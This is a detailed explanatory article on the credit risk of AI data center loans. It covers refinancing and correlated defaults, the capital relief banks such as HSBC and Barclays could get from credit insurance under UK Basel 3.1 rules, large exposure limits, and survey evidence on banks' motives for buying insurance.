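Suppose the new lender also wants cover of 1.30 and $50 million of principal a year. With $234 million of income, the company can afford payments of $180 million, which leaves $130 million for interest. At the old rate of 6.5%, that would support a loan of $2 billion, more than enough to repay the old one. At 9%, it would support only $1.44 billion, and the owners would have to add $206 million. If the rent had also fallen by 10% on renewal, they would have to add $428 million. Owners who thought the building was worth less than its debt might refuse to add the money, and the company would default even though it had never missed a payment. An insurer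 covering half of the loan could then face a claim of $825 million, before any money recovered from selling the building.

Rating agencies paid more attention to refinancing risk in 2026. KBRA (2026) wrote in January that this risk had become more prominent, particularly for loans that borrowers repay only in part before maturity. Moody's highlighted construction setbacks and data center loans coming due between 2027 and 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026). In December, Asthana (2026) noted in *Data-centre debt faces a reckoning over leverage and refinancing* that assumptions about refinancing are still unproven in Asia, where HSBC does some of its data center lending.

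Even with Meta as the tenant, CleanSpark had to offer investors large concessions to finance a data center it is developing, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026) reported S&P's view that credit was unlikely to disappear entirely, but that weaker borrowers could pay more for it and lose access sooner.

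### Why many loans could fail together

One event could cause many data center loans to default. If ten loans each have a 1% chance of default in a year and the defaults are unrelated, the chance that at least five default in the same year is about one in 41 million. If all ten buildings have the same tenant, and the loans all default if it fails but not otherwise, the chance that all ten default in a year is one in 100. The expected number of defaults is the same in both cases, so a bank that looked only at averages would miss the difference.

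Real portfolios fall somewhere between these extremes. A bank may have lent to ten project companies with different owners and sites, but a few hyperscalers and AI developers may pay most of the rent. This is also why a bank may want to limit what it lends against a single tenant. When Oracle sent its notice about Project Jupiter, investors briefly demanded higher yields on the debt of other data centers that Oracle was going to rent, although those sites did not have the New Mexico project's permit problems.

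In a November working paper, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su mapped the payments that AI infrastructure companies owed one another and modeled a period in which AI proved less productive than expected, to measure how far financial trouble could spread. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread* that private losses fell by roughly 30% when they stopped missed payments from passing between the main companies. Most of the modeled losses therefore remained even when missed payments did not spread this way. The model does not estimate how likely such a period is.

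Weak demand for AI would hurt even tenants that have no contracts with each other. They would all need less computing power, and hyperscalers might move work from rented buildings into ones they own. Landlords would then be looking for new tenants at the same time. Projects could also run into trouble together when they need to refinance. If lenders lose confidence in AI in 2028, every project with a loan maturing that year would struggle to replace it, even if its tenants are still paying rent.

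Hepp estimates that a severe fall in confidence could cause $60 billion to $140 billion of credit losses. Hepp's main categories of AI debt total about $1.07 trillion, so the losses would be roughly 6% to 13% of that debt. The estimate is an illustration, not a forecast. Private credit funds would take much of the loss before banks did, because banks tend to hold the safer claims.

### The case for low risk

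Lenders have good reasons to expect repayment from most of these projects. The largest tenants are among the richest companies in the world. In May, analysts at the investment firm PIMCO wrote that four of the five big hyperscalers had little net debt relative to their earnings, according to International Banker's *Financing the AI Boom* (2026). A fall in these companies' share prices would not stop them paying rent. Asset managers such as Blue Owl, Ares and Blackstone also stress that their tenants have signed long leases, although these firms earn money from data center investments and have an interest in making them sound safe.

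The shortage of power protects lenders on finished data centers. If a tenant leaves a site that already has a large grid connection, another company may take the site rather than wait years for a new connection. Moratoriums endanger unfinished projects, but they also limit competition for finished ones, so a lender to an open data center may be better off after the county bans new data centers.

Banks are also protected by the owners' money, which absorbs losses first. In the example, the property would have to lose 23% of its $2.6 billion cost before it was worth less than the $2 billion loan. At Hyperion, a loss of about 10% would be enough, so Meta's guarantee matters more there.

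The risk in this case comes from how much the hyperscalers are spending. In August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) projected that all six hyperscalers it studied would spend more cash than they generated in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Moody's expected the five largest US hyperscalers and CoreWeave to invest $800 billion in 2026, compared with $644 billion of cash flow after dividends in the year to June, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). In October, Mark Habib, who leads S&P's work on digital infrastructure, said the largest hyperscalers may have more AI-related debt exposure than public information shows, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). Companies this large can spend more cash than they generate for several years without missing rent,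 but their guarantees are worth less if they have given many of them.

So far the rating agencies have warned about data center debt much more than they have downgraded it. S&P said in its October report that delays and local opposition had barely affected ratings. It had been cautious from the start with bonds backed by data center leases. Of the 70 slices of such bonds that it rated between 2020 and 2025, 42 got an A-, 12 got an A, and none got higher than an A, according to GlobalCapital's *S&P is right to keep triple-A away from data center ABS*. These bonds mostly depend on finished buildings with tenants, so their good ratings are little guide to the risk of a loan to a site still waiting for power.

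## How much capital would the insurance free?

A UK bank that insured half of a $10 billion loan portfolio might need $350 million less capital, or no less. The saving depends on how the bank calculates the risk weights of its loans and how safe its regulator considers the insurers. UK rules on both will change on 1 January 2027, about two months after the reports on HSBC and Barclays.

Insurance frees capital by allowing the bank to use the insurer's risk weight in place of the borrower's for the part of the loan the insurer covers. The rest of the loan keeps the borrower's risk weight.

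Suppose a bank has $10 billion of data center loans with a risk weight of 100%, and it insures half of each loan with a company that has a risk weight of 50%. (The example is invented, though the total is close to the amount in the reports about Barclays.) Its risk-weighted assets are

without insurance: $10 billion × 100% = $10 billion

with insurance: $5 billion × 100% + $5 billion × 50% = $7.5 billion.

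If the bank aims for a capital ratio of 14%, about the same as HSBC's, it needs $1.4 billion of capital without the insurance and $1.05 billion with it. The $350 million difference could support another $2.5 billion of uninsured loans at a 100% risk weight.

If shareholders expect a return of 12% a year, $350 million of capital costs the bank $42 million a year. That is 0.84% of the $5 billion it insured, so a bank that cared only about capital could pay a premium of up to 0.84% without losing money. For other risk weights,

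break-even premium = (loan's risk weight − insurer's risk weight) × capital target × cost of capital

= (100% − 50%) × 14% × 12% = 0.84%.

### What the 0.84% leaves out

The calculation leaves out the claims that the insurers would pay. If the loans have a 1% annual probability of default and a 40% loss given default, the expected loss on the insured half is 0.4% a year, or $20 million. Adding this to the capital benefit raises the break-even premium to 1.24%. The policy in the earlier example cost 1%, so it would be worth buying.

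12% probably overstates what the bank saves. The loans still need funding, so if the bank returns $350 million to shareholders, it has to borrow the same amount. At an interest rate of 5%, that costs $17.5 million a year and reduces the capital benefit from $42 million to $24.5 million, or 0.49% of the insured amount. Adding back the expected loss brings the break-even premium to 0.89%, so the 1% policy now costs more than it saves. If the bank uses the capital for new loans, the benefit depends on what those loans earn. Taxes, broker's commission and legal fees would also change the figures.

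The insurance would free less capital at first, because banks usually pay out data center loans in stages as construction proceeds. For most commitments, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, will count 40% of the money promised but not yet lent as a loan (*PS9/24*, 2024). But to claim full protection, the bank has to insure the whole commitment rather than 40% of it, since the borrower may eventually draw it all. If the borrower had drawn none of the $10 billion in the example, insuring half of it would cut risk-weighted assets by $1 billion instead of $2.5 billion, and the reduction would grow as the bank paid out the loan.

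Insurance frees less capital if the policy ends before the loan does. Under the usual adjustment, a three-year policy on a loan with at least five years left counts for only about 58% of its face value. Insurance also does not improve a bank's leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets without weighting them for risk.

### The formula for corporate loans

The example used round numbers for the risk weights. Under the standardized approach, a small bank takes them from a table provided by the regulator. A large bank can get permission to use the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, in which it puts its own estimates into a formula. In the foundation version, the bank estimates the PD and the regulator sets the LGD. In the advanced version, the bank estimates both.

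The version of the formula in the Prudential Regulation Authority's rulebook for 2027 gives the risk weight (RW) of a corporate loan that has not defaulted:

$$RW = 12.5 \times \left[ LGD \times N\left( \frac{G(PD)}{\sqrt{1-R}} + \sqrt{\frac{R}{1-R}} \times G(0.999) \right) - LGD \times PD \right] \times \frac{1 + (M - 2.5) \times b}{1 - 1.5 \times b}$$

The terms are:

- *N(x)* is the probability that a standard normal variable, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, is no greater than *x*. *G* is the reverse, so it turns a probability into a point on that curve.
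- *R* is the correlation, a measure of how much borrowers' fortunes depend on the same economy. It runs from about 12% for the riskiest companies to 24% for the safest, and is very nearly 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD).
- *M* is the remaining maturity of the loan in years, with a general cap of five.
- *b* is the maturity adjustment factor, (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)².
- 12.5 is 1 ÷ 8%. It converts an amount of capital into risk-weighted assets, because the basic international requirement is 8%.

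The long expression after *N* estimates what share of loans of this type would default in a year so bad that it comes once in a thousand years. Multiplying by the LGD gives the loss in that year. The formula then subtracts the expected loss, which the bank is supposed to cover from its income and provisions, and raises the result for longer loans because the borrower has more time to deteriorate.

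If the insurer is large, meaning it has total assets of at least £79 billion, the bank must also multiply *R* by 1.25, because big financial companies tend to get into trouble at the same time. The table applies the formula to a borrower and a large insurer, using a five-year maturity and invented PDs for both.

| | Borrower | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 1% | 0.05% |
| LGD | 40% | 45% |
| Default rate in the one-in-1,000 year | 14.0% | 2.8% |
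| Loss in that year, less the expected loss | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| After the maturity adjustment | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| Risk weight | 110% | 46% |

The maturity adjustment triples the insurer's figure but raises the borrower's by only 69%, because a very safe company's credit quality can deteriorate more over five years than that of a company that is already fairly risky.

Substituting the insurer's 46% risk weight for the borrower's 110% frees $451 million of capital on $5 billion of insured loans. The break-even premium is 1.08%, before counting expected losses. These results depend heavily on the insurer's PD and LGD. If its PD were 0.10% instead of 0.05%, its risk weight would be 65%, and the insurance would free $318 million. The risk weight is proportional to LGD, so an LGD of 22.5% would halve the insurer's risk weight from 46% to 23%.

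The rules treat the insured half as though the bank had lent the money directly to the insurer, which has a one-in-2,000 chance of defaulting in a year. This is cautious in one respect, because the bank loses money on that half only if the borrower and the insurer both default. If the two defaults were unrelated, the chance of both in the same year would be 1% × 0.05%, or one in 200,000. How much extra capital relief the bank should get for this depends on whether insurers would be in trouble in the same crisis as data centers.

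### Fixed categories for project finance

Many data center loans are project finance, and a bank may not have enough past defaults to estimate their probability of default. The alternative is slotting, in which the bank grades each loan against a list of criteria and uses the fixed risk weight for that grade. The risk weight is 70% for a strong loan, 90% for a good one, 115% for a satisfactory one and 250% for a weak one. If the loan has less than two and a half years left, the weight falls to 50% for a strong loan and 70% for a good one.

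From 2027, UK banks can also use a 50% risk weight for a longer loan that is "substantially stronger" than the strong grade requires. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects this to correspond to a credit rating of about BBB+ or better. A project with a long lease to a highly rated hyperscaler might qualify.

For a slotted loan, the bank must use the insurer's standardized risk weight, even if it uses its own estimates when it lends to that insurer directly. The insurer also needs an external credit rating. The standardized risk weight is 50% for a company rated A and 20% for one rated AA. The table shows how much capital the bank would free by insuring $5 billion of slotted loans at the same 14% target. It also shows the premium at which the insurance would break even on capital relief alone, assuming a 12% cost of capital.

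| Grade of the loan | Loan's risk weight | Capital freed, insurer rated A | Break-even | Capital freed, insurer rated AA | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantially stronger | 50% | None | 0% | $210 million | 0.50% |
| Strong | 70% | $140 million | 0.34% | $350 million | 0.84% |
| Good | 90% | $280 million | 0.67% | $490 million | 1.18% |
| Satisfactory | 115% | $455 million | 1.09% | $665 million | 1.60% |

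The regulator says most project finance loans under slotting are in the strong category. For these, a policy from an A-rated insurer would free only $140 million, less than half the amount in the first example. Insuring the safest loans with an A-rated company would free no capital, so a bank would need another reason to pay the premium, such as making room under a limit on its data center lending.

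The insurance would also slightly reduce what banks deduct from capital for expected losses. Banks that use IRB or slotting have to deduct any expected losses not covered by provisions from their highest-quality capital. Under the new rules, they will not calculate an expected loss on the insured part of a slotted loan. On $5 billion of loans with an expected loss of 0.4% and no provisions, this would add as much as $20 million of capital. To avoid counting the insurance twice, a bank that substitutes the insurer's risk weight has to ignore the policy when it grades the loan.

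Some loans for leased data centers may count as income-producing real estate instead of project finance. The rulebook uses that category for loans whose repayment depends mainly on the cash a property generates, such as loans for offices, warehouses and hotels. The usual risk weights are the same in both categories. But a loan for a building that starts construction without a tenant could count as high-volatility commercial real estate, which has a risk weight of 95% if the loan is graded "strong" and 120% if it is graded "good". Insuring $5 billion of these loans with an A-rated company would free $315 million of capital if they were strong, or $490 million if they were good. Premiums would presumably be higher too.

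The reports on the October talks do not give the method that HSBC or Barclays uses for these loans. The banks may use more than one, since the rules allow a different approach for each type of lending. The Prudential Regulation Authority says UK banks also need a written policy on how they account for each type of unfunded protection. HSBC was discussing project finance, so slotting is a reasonable guess for its loans. Barclays' "AI infrastructure" debt could also include ordinary corporate loans to companies that rent out computing power, and the formula would apply to those loans.

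So the same $5 billion of insurance could free between zero and more than $600 million of capital. An outsider would need to know the method, the loans' grades and the insurers' ratings to tell whether the capital relief would have covered the premium.

### What changes on 1 January 2027

The biggest change affects banks that estimate their own LGDs. Until the end of 2026, a UK bank with permission to use the advanced approach for insurers can use its own estimate of an insurer's LGD in the formula. The new rules end that approach for exposures to banks, insurers and other financial companies. A bank can still estimate an insurer's PD, but if it substitutes the insurer's LGD, it has to use the regulator's figure, 45% for a senior unsecured claim.

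The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26*, published on 20 January 2026, contains the final rules. It did not substantively change the earlier policy on credit risk, so the 45% figure stands.

The next table shows how much the LGD matters for $5 billion of insured loans to the borrower in the earlier example, whose own risk weight is 110%. The insurer's PD is again 0.05%.

| LGD on the insured part | Risk weight | Capital freed | Break-even premium for capital relief alone |
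|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | $701 million | 1.68% |
| 22.5% | 23% | $612 million | 1.47% |
| 40% | 41% | $487 million | 1.17% |
| 45% | 46% | $451 million | 1.08% |

A bank that estimated a loss given default of 10% for its insurers would lose $250 million of relief when the rules change. A policy costing 1.3% would be worth buying for its capital benefit alone in 2026, but not in 2027.

The loss may be a little smaller. Under the new rules, a bank that substitutes the insurer's PD can choose between the insurer's prescribed LGD and the loan's own LGD. The prescribed LGD for senior unsecured loans to ordinary companies falls from 45% to 40% at the same time, so a bank using the foundation approach would choose 40% here. Good collateral could lower the loan's LGD further, but it would also reduce the risk weight of the uninsured loan, so the insurance would save less capital.

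For slotted loans, the calculation uses the insurer's standardized risk weight, which depends on the insurer's credit rating and not on the 45% LGD. The new rules make insurance more useful for some of these loans because they extend risk-weight substitution to slotting. A bank could therefore gain on its project finance loans from the same reform that reduces the benefit of insuring its corporate loans.

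The other important change is the output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can lower its capital requirement. Once the floor is fully phased in, a large UK bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5% of what they would be under the standardized approach, apart from an adjustment for provisions. If the floor sets a bank's total, insurance frees capital only by lowering the standardized figure. In the first example, the standardized figure falls by $2.5 billion, the floor falls by 72.5% of that, and the bank frees $254 million instead of $350 million.

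### Could the date explain the timing?

Both banks were looking for cover shortly before the rules changed. Nothing in the PRA's policy statements indicates that insurance policies signed in 2026 can keep the old treatment. If they could, the deadline might have made the banks hurry.

From 2027, a policy will not qualify for capital relief if the insurer can change the cover on its own to the bank's disadvantage. Four respondents to the consultation complained that checking every existing contract for such clauses would be a burden, so the Prudential Regulation Authority exempted older contracts from this condition until July 2028. (The 2024 text applied the exemption to contracts agreed before January 2026, when the rules were due to start; the start date later moved back a year.) The regulator announced no similar exemption from the 45% LGD.

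A policy signed in November 2026 would therefore get the old LGD for less than two months, on loans that might last for years, so the old LGD was a poor reason to rush. The change could not have surprised the banks either, because the regulator had confirmed the figure in September 2024 and published the final rules nine months before the talks became public.

If HSBC uses slotting for project finance, it may have wanted policies ready for January, when risk-weight substitution becomes available for those loans. Either bank may also have been planning how to meet its capital target under Basel 3.1 as a whole. These are inferences, and no published account connects the talks to the new rules. The growth in data center borrowing is enough on its own to explain why the banks were looking for insurance in autumn 2026.

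### Is 45% too high for an insurer?

Sixteen respondents to the UK consultation commented on the treatment of credit insurance. They argued that an LGD of 45% was excessive because an insolvent insurer has to pay policyholders before its other creditors. They also said that insurers are less exposed to the economic cycle than banks, that insurers have their own regulators, and that a high LGD would push banks toward riskier hedges.

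The regulator was not persuaded. It pointed out that some of these arguments concern an insurer's probability of default, which banks can still estimate, and that there was little evidence on the loss given default.

It also questioned whether policyholders' priority was worth much, because policy claims make up the majority of most insurers' liabilities, so policyholders would mostly be sharing the assets with one another. Suppose an insurer fails with enough assets to pay 55% of what it owes. If all creditors ranked equally, each would lose 45%. If policyholders came first and accounted for 90% of the liabilities, they would recover 55 ÷ 90, or 61%, and lose 39%. If they accounted for 70%, they would lose 21%.

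The strength of the objection therefore depends on the share. "The majority" could mean 60%, which would make the LGD 8% in this example, or 95%, which would make it 42%. Both sides could make a better case with figures for the insurers that cover bank loans.

EU banks have already been through a similar change. ICISA, a trade body for credit insurers, says banks with internal models used LGDs that reflected the actual risk of credit insurance before 2025. EU lawmakers then asked the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts many of the detailed EU banking rules, to study whether insurance deserved special treatment.

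The EBA published its answer in the autumn of 2024. According to GTR's *Credit insurance market braces for Basel 3.1*, the EBA concluded that neither the theory nor the data justified departing from the international Basel standards, and that insurance should be treated much like guarantees and other credit protection. The EBA also noted that no credit insurer in the EU had defaulted so far.

That record is good evidence that insurers have a low PD. But it can't be used to estimate their LGD, which is an average over defaults, because it contains no defaults. The EBA took the lack of data as a reason to keep the standard figure. An insurer could reply that the standard figure isn't based on data about insurers either.

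The International Trade and Forfaiting Association (ITFA), which represents companies in trade finance, argued that the LGD should be at most 22.5% for well-rated insurers. In the example above, lowering the LGD from 45% to 22.5% would free another $161 million of capital, worth about $19 million a year. Banks that buy insurance and insurers that sell it have an obvious interest in the lower figure. The seniority argument gives some support to an LGD below 45%, but in the failed-insurer example it produces 22.5% only if policy claims are about 71% of liabilities.

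Another complaint, made in TXF's *What Basel 4 gets wrong about private credit insurance*, is that the framework does not explicitly recognize such insurance, although private insurers help banks lend in developing countries and finance infrastructure. The UK regulator answered that the standards already prescribe a loss given default for an insurer's promise to pay: 45% for a senior claim on a financial company and 75% for a subordinated one. It left open a change if better evidence emerged, but said it would prefer countries to agree on it together.

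For Barclays and HSBC, the dispute matters most for corporate loans that use the formula. Even if ITFA won on every point, the capital relief on a slotted loan would not change.

### Why an American bank would free nothing

Under US rules, credit insurance generally does not reduce a bank's capital requirement. An American bank that insured half of the $10 billion portfolio would still have $10 billion of risk-weighted assets. At a 1% premium, the insurance would cost $50 million a year and cover $20 million of expected losses. The bank would need another reason to pay the remaining $30 million, such as making room under a lending limit.

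HSBC and Barclays both have subsidiaries in the United States that must meet American capital rules on their own. If one of these subsidiaries holds the loans, the insurance could lower the group's capital requirement under British rules without lowering the subsidiary's. The banks have not disclosed which of their companies hold the loans.

Marsh has been lobbying US regulators to let credit insurance reduce banks' capital requirements. Azi Larsen told Duarte and Johnson that the broker hoped for "a positive answer" by the end of 2026. On 10 November, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the Fed would complete its latest capital rules in the coming weeks. The package was expected to lower the capital surcharge for the biggest banks and change the risk-based requirements for midsize and large ones. Duarte and Johnson did not report that the package would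 recognize credit insurance.

A lower surcharge would reduce the capital that the biggest US banks hold against every loan, so it would make any future relief from insurance slightly less valuable. If the Fed accepted Marsh's argument and adopted substitution on the terms of the first example, an American bank with the same 14% target could free the same $350 million, and would have a much stronger reason to compete with HSBC and Barclays for insurers.

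## Were the banks close to their limits on data center lending?

HSBC and Barclays were probably well within the legal limit on lending to a single borrower. Either could have been close to a tighter internal limit, but banks rarely publish those. Most of the evidence that banks seek credit insurance because they are near their limits comes from other lenders.

### The legal limit

A UK bank's exposure to one borrower or one group of connected borrowers normally cannot exceed 25% of its Tier 1 capital. Tier 1 is CET1 plus certain bonds that can absorb losses while the bank is still in business. *CP14/24* (2024), a consultation paper from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), says the limit is meant to protect a bank from large losses if one customer suddenly defaults. An exposure counts as "large" from 10% of Tier 1 under the PRA's *Large Exposures (CRR)* rules.

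This limit doesn't depend on risk weights, so insurance can let a bank lend more even where it frees no capital. For example, insuring half of $10 billion of the safest project loans with an A-rated company could still reduce the bank's exposure to the borrowers by $5 billion.

The legal limit also does not cap a bank's total lending to an industry. A bank with $20 billion of Tier 1 capital could lend $4 billion to each of ten unconnected data center borrowers without breaking the 25% rule. Those loans would total $40 billion, twice its Tier 1 capital.

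### When one tenant pays the rent on every loan

The borrowers in a data center portfolio may be less independent than they look. Since January 2026, UK banks have had to follow the expectations in the PRA's *Identification of groups of connected clients for large exposures purposes*, which explains when several borrowers count as one. A bank should consider whether a borrower gets much of its income from a customer it could not easily replace, and the PRA gives a landlord's rent as an example. Two borrowers may also be connected if they expect to repay their loans from the same source and neither has enough other income to do so.

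Suppose the bank with $20 billion of Tier 1 capital, whose legal limit is $5 billion, has lent $1.5 billion to each of four project companies. The companies have different owners and are building in different states. Each loan is 7.5% of Tier 1 capital, too small to count as large. But the same hyperscaler will rent all four buildings, and none of the companies has any other income. If the hyperscaler stopped paying, all four could default, so the bank has to add the loans together:

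4 × $1.5 billion = $6 billion, or 30% of Tier 1 capital.

That is $1 billion over the limit. The bank must group the four companies even if it has never lent to the hyperscaler itself. If it has also lent the hyperscaler $500 million, the total is $6.5 billion.

The bank can keep the loans separate if it can show the regulator that the tenant would be easy to replace. That would be easier to show for a finished building with a large grid connection in a region short of power than for a half-built one designed around a single company's chips.

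Dependence can also pass through several companies. If an AI developer provides most of a neocloud's income, and the neocloud pays most of a project company's rent, all three belong in the same group. If a project company would fail if it lost either of its two tenants, its full loan counts toward the bank's total for each tenant.

A bank may miss these links. The PRA expects a thorough investigation only when lending to one client exceeds 5% of Tier 1 capital, which is $1 billion in this example. Loans of $900 million to each of four linked clients would fall below that threshold but total 18% of Tier 1 capital. The bank must still use what it knows and take reasonable steps to find connections.

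### How insuring half of a loan makes room

If the bank insured half of each $1.5 billion loan and the policies qualified under the rules, its exposure to the group would fall from $6 billion to $3 billion, or 15% of Tier 1 capital. That would take the bank from $1 billion over the limit to $2 billion under it.

The bank can lend more than $2 billion in that space if it insures the new loans too:

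new lending = room under the limit ÷ (1 − insured share) = $2 billion ÷ (1 − 50%) = $4 billion.

With 75% of each new loan insured, it could lend $8 billion, as long as it was confident that the insurers would pay.

The insured part may then count toward the bank's limit for the insurer. Under the version of the UK rule in the PRA's *Article 403 Substitution Approach*, a bank "may" treat the guaranteed part of a loan as an exposure to the guarantor if the guarantor's risk weight under the standardized approach is no higher than the borrower's. An A-rated insurer, with a risk weight of 50%, would normally meet this condition when the borrower is an unrated project company, whose risk weight is typically about 100%.

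Since June 2021, banks in the EU have had to use the substitution approach, which counts the insured part of a loan as exposure to the insurer. According to Better Regulation's *Article 403 Substitution approach*, the EU text uses "shall" instead of "may". The PRA proposed the same change for the UK in its 2024 consultation, because a bank could otherwise reduce its recorded exposure to borrowers while building up a large, unrecorded dependence on one insurer. In *PS14/25*, the PRA said it expected to finalize this part of its proposals in 2026.

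If the four insurers in the earlier policy took the same shares here, the largest would cover 40% of the insured $3 billion. The bank's exposure to that insurer would be $1.2 billion, or 6% of Tier 1 capital, which is below the 25% limit. But if the bank also insured half of another $20 billion of loans with the same insurers in the same shares, that exposure would reach $5.2 billion and break the limit. A bank that uses insurance heavily therefore needs many insurers. The PRA thought some banks might have to reduce their exposure to particular protection providers, but did not expect the overall effect to be material.

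### The limits banks set for themselves

A bank can set lower limits for any borrower, tenant, country or industry. The bank in the example might decide to risk no more than $2 billion on one tenant and $10 billion on data centers as a whole. Insuring half the value of the four loans would satisfy the regulator but leave the bank $1 billion over its own limit for the tenant. It would have to insure two thirds of each loan to get down to $2 billion.

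A bank sets its own internal limits, so it can decide how insurance counts toward them. It might count a policy that fails the regulatory conditions, or deduct only part of the insured amount in case the insurer refuses to pay. If the limit applies to total lending before any protection is deducted, insurance doesn't allow the bank to lend more. Managers can also raise the limit, so a bank that has "hit its limit" on data centers has decided that it does not want more of the risk. Reaching such a limit could be a stronger sign of concern about AI loans than a shortage of capital.

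How close a bank appears to be to an industry limit also depends on which companies it counts. The Chicago Fed's *AI tail risk for banks* classifies software, energy and semiconductor companies as AI-adjacent. Large US banks' commitments to those industries rose from about 9% of their total commercial and industrial commitments in 2015 to 13%. A bank that counted only data centers would get a very different figure, and could leave out loans to a power company whose main new customer is a data center.

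### Why banks say they buy insurance

The most detailed evidence on banks' motives comes from a survey that the IACPM and ITFA run every two years. In IACPM's *2025 Global Survey on Credit Risk Insurance* (2026), 42 banks and four multilateral development banks ranked their three main goals in using credit insurance.

| Goal | Ranked first | Ranked in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Lend more while complying with internal credit limits | 46% | 91% |
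| Regulatory capital relief or a higher return on capital | 33% | 74% |
| Reduce concentration in an industry or exposure to one event | 15% | 46% |

Limits rank first on this measure. But the most popular answer combines two goals, so a bank that mainly wanted to grow would choose it as readily as one worried about concentration. Its popularity supports the view that banks insure loans to lend more at least as well as the view that they are near their limits.

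Capital relief moves ahead of risk reduction when the survey results are weighted by dollars insured instead of counted by bank. At the end of 2024, the banks had insured $134 billion at least partly to obtain capital relief, or 74% of the amount for which they gave a reason. They had insured another $47 billion only to reduce risk. IACPM commented that banks might not have insured the $134 billion without the relief. Each bank's ranking counts equally, but five banks held 55% of all the insured exposure in mid-2025, so the dollar totals mostly reflect a few large users.

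Both results can be true of the same loan. Suppose a bank has reached its limit for a tenant, so it insures half of a new $1 billion loan at an annual premium of 1% of the insured amount, or $5 million. Expected losses on that half are $2 million a year. If the loan is in the strong slotting grade and the insurer is rated A, the capital relief is worth about $1.7 million a year, on the assumptions used earlier. After subtracting both from the premium, the bank pays about $1.3 million a year for room under its limit. Without capital relief it would pay $3 million, and might turn the loan down. The bank's main goal is to stay within its limit, but the policy still counts toward the $134 billion.

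The insurers' association ICISA has published conflicting results on whether banks buy credit insurance mainly to manage their limits or to get capital relief. In late 2024, ICISA wrote that banks "highlight limit management as the primary purpose, with capital relief secondary", but it did not give the number of banks or the size of the gap. Its survey of insurers found that capital relief was the dominant driver of banks' demand, ahead of managing limits and exposures, according to Trade Treasury Payments' *Credit cycles tighten while pricing holds*. Banks are better placed to know their own reasons, but insurers see which deals fall through when a policy brings too little capital relief.

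### What happened when capital relief shrank

EU rules that took effect in January 2025 are a partial test of whether banks buy insurance mainly for capital relief. The rules cut the relief that many banks got from insurance but did not change their reasons for limiting concentrated lending. If capital relief were the main motive, EU banks should have bought less insurance after that.

EU banks' insured exposure fell slightly, from $129 billion at the end of 2024 to $124 billion in June 2025, after growing by $15 billion the year before. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, attributed the fall to the new rules in its *Response to discussion on the simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework* (2026). Banks in Western Europe outside the EU, a group that would include British banks, increased their insured exposure from $20 billion to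 $25 billion over the same six months. The survey covered only about seven firms from this group, so a single active bank could account for much of the rise.

Six months is a short time for this test because policies can last for years, so most of the June 2025 total probably came from insurance that banks had bought under the old rules. New purchases could have fallen by much more than 4%. In June 2025, Silja Calac, an ITFA board member, told an industry event that the change often made insurance "economically unviable" (Spong, 2025, *ITFA Keeps Pressure on Regulators to Change Credit Risk Insurance Stance*). Banks also told the IACPM that weak capital relief had become a much bigger obstacle than in 2023, and GTR's *Banks’ use of credit insurance falters, pausing growth run* linked this to the new rules.

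But the amount that banks worldwide insured only to reduce risk rose from $47 billion to $53 billion, while the amount they insured at least partly for capital relief fell from $134 billion to $128 billion. Some banks were evidently willing to pay for insurance without capital relief, unless they had just changed the reason they gave for existing policies. The figures are the banks' own unaudited estimates.

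### American banks without capital relief

The United States offers a longer record of how banks use credit insurance when it generally brings no capital relief. American lenders increasingly use it to cap their exposures, but Azi Larsen of Marsh told Duarte and Johnson that they had traditionally preferred other hedges because insurance does not free capital.

The survey supports both parts of this account. Banks in the EU, the rest of Europe and the Asia-Pacific region held about $178 billion of the $191 billion insured at the end of 2024, according to IACPM's *Global Banks Cite Credit Risk Insurance As One of The Most Important* (2026). That leaves at most $13 billion for North American banks, although they made up a fifth of the survey's participants. Banks in the Americas ranked insurance fifth among their tools for reducing credit risk, while those in the Asia-Pacific region ranked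 it first.

So before the recent surge in AI lending, banks in America bought some insurance just to stay within their limits, but not much. Capital rules may not explain the whole gap between American and European banks. The IACPM also points to Europe's smaller capital markets, which make it harder for banks there to sell loans or bonds to investors instead.

Almost all the sources that describe these motives, including Marsh, are selling something or want a rule changed. AXA XL's reinsurance business argued in Intelligent Insurer's *Credit and surety insurance sees strong growth* that the new capital rules were not a major threat because banks also use insurance to manage internal limits and industry concentrations. An insurer has reason to emphasize limits when reassuring investors about future demand, and capital when asking a regulator for more relief. The EU and US figures are more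 useful than either argument because they show what banks did when capital relief was small or absent.

### Other banks that reached their limits

There is better evidence that data center loans have reached some banks' internal limits. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that the loans had grown so large that individual banks were hitting their limits on concentrated risk. The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks* named JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank SMBC among the lenders looking for ways to pass the risk to investors.

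The main example was a $38 billion package of loans for data centers in Texas and Wisconsin that Oracle will rent. JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG had spent more than six months trying to distribute it to other lenders, and some banks had tried to sell their loans at a discount, according to Tech Newsday's *Banks look to offload AI data centre debt*. Selling at a discount means taking a guaranteed loss on a loan that is still being repaid on time, so these banks must have badly wanted room under their lending limits or had doubts about the loans. Matthew Moniot of the investment firm Man Group said that with loans of this size "banks very quickly start choking". He helps run a business that shares credit risk with banks, so he benefits when they need to unload it.

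Repayment of the $18 billion loan for Project Jupiter also depends on Oracle's rent. Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025) reported that MUFG was one of the four banks leading that loan too. The two financings total $56 billion. A bank that took $2 billion of each would have $4 billion that depended on Oracle, before counting any direct loans to the company. As in the four-loan example, this concentration helps explain why a bank might refuse another Oracle project while still lending to one that Microsoft rents. No comparable report appears to name Meta.

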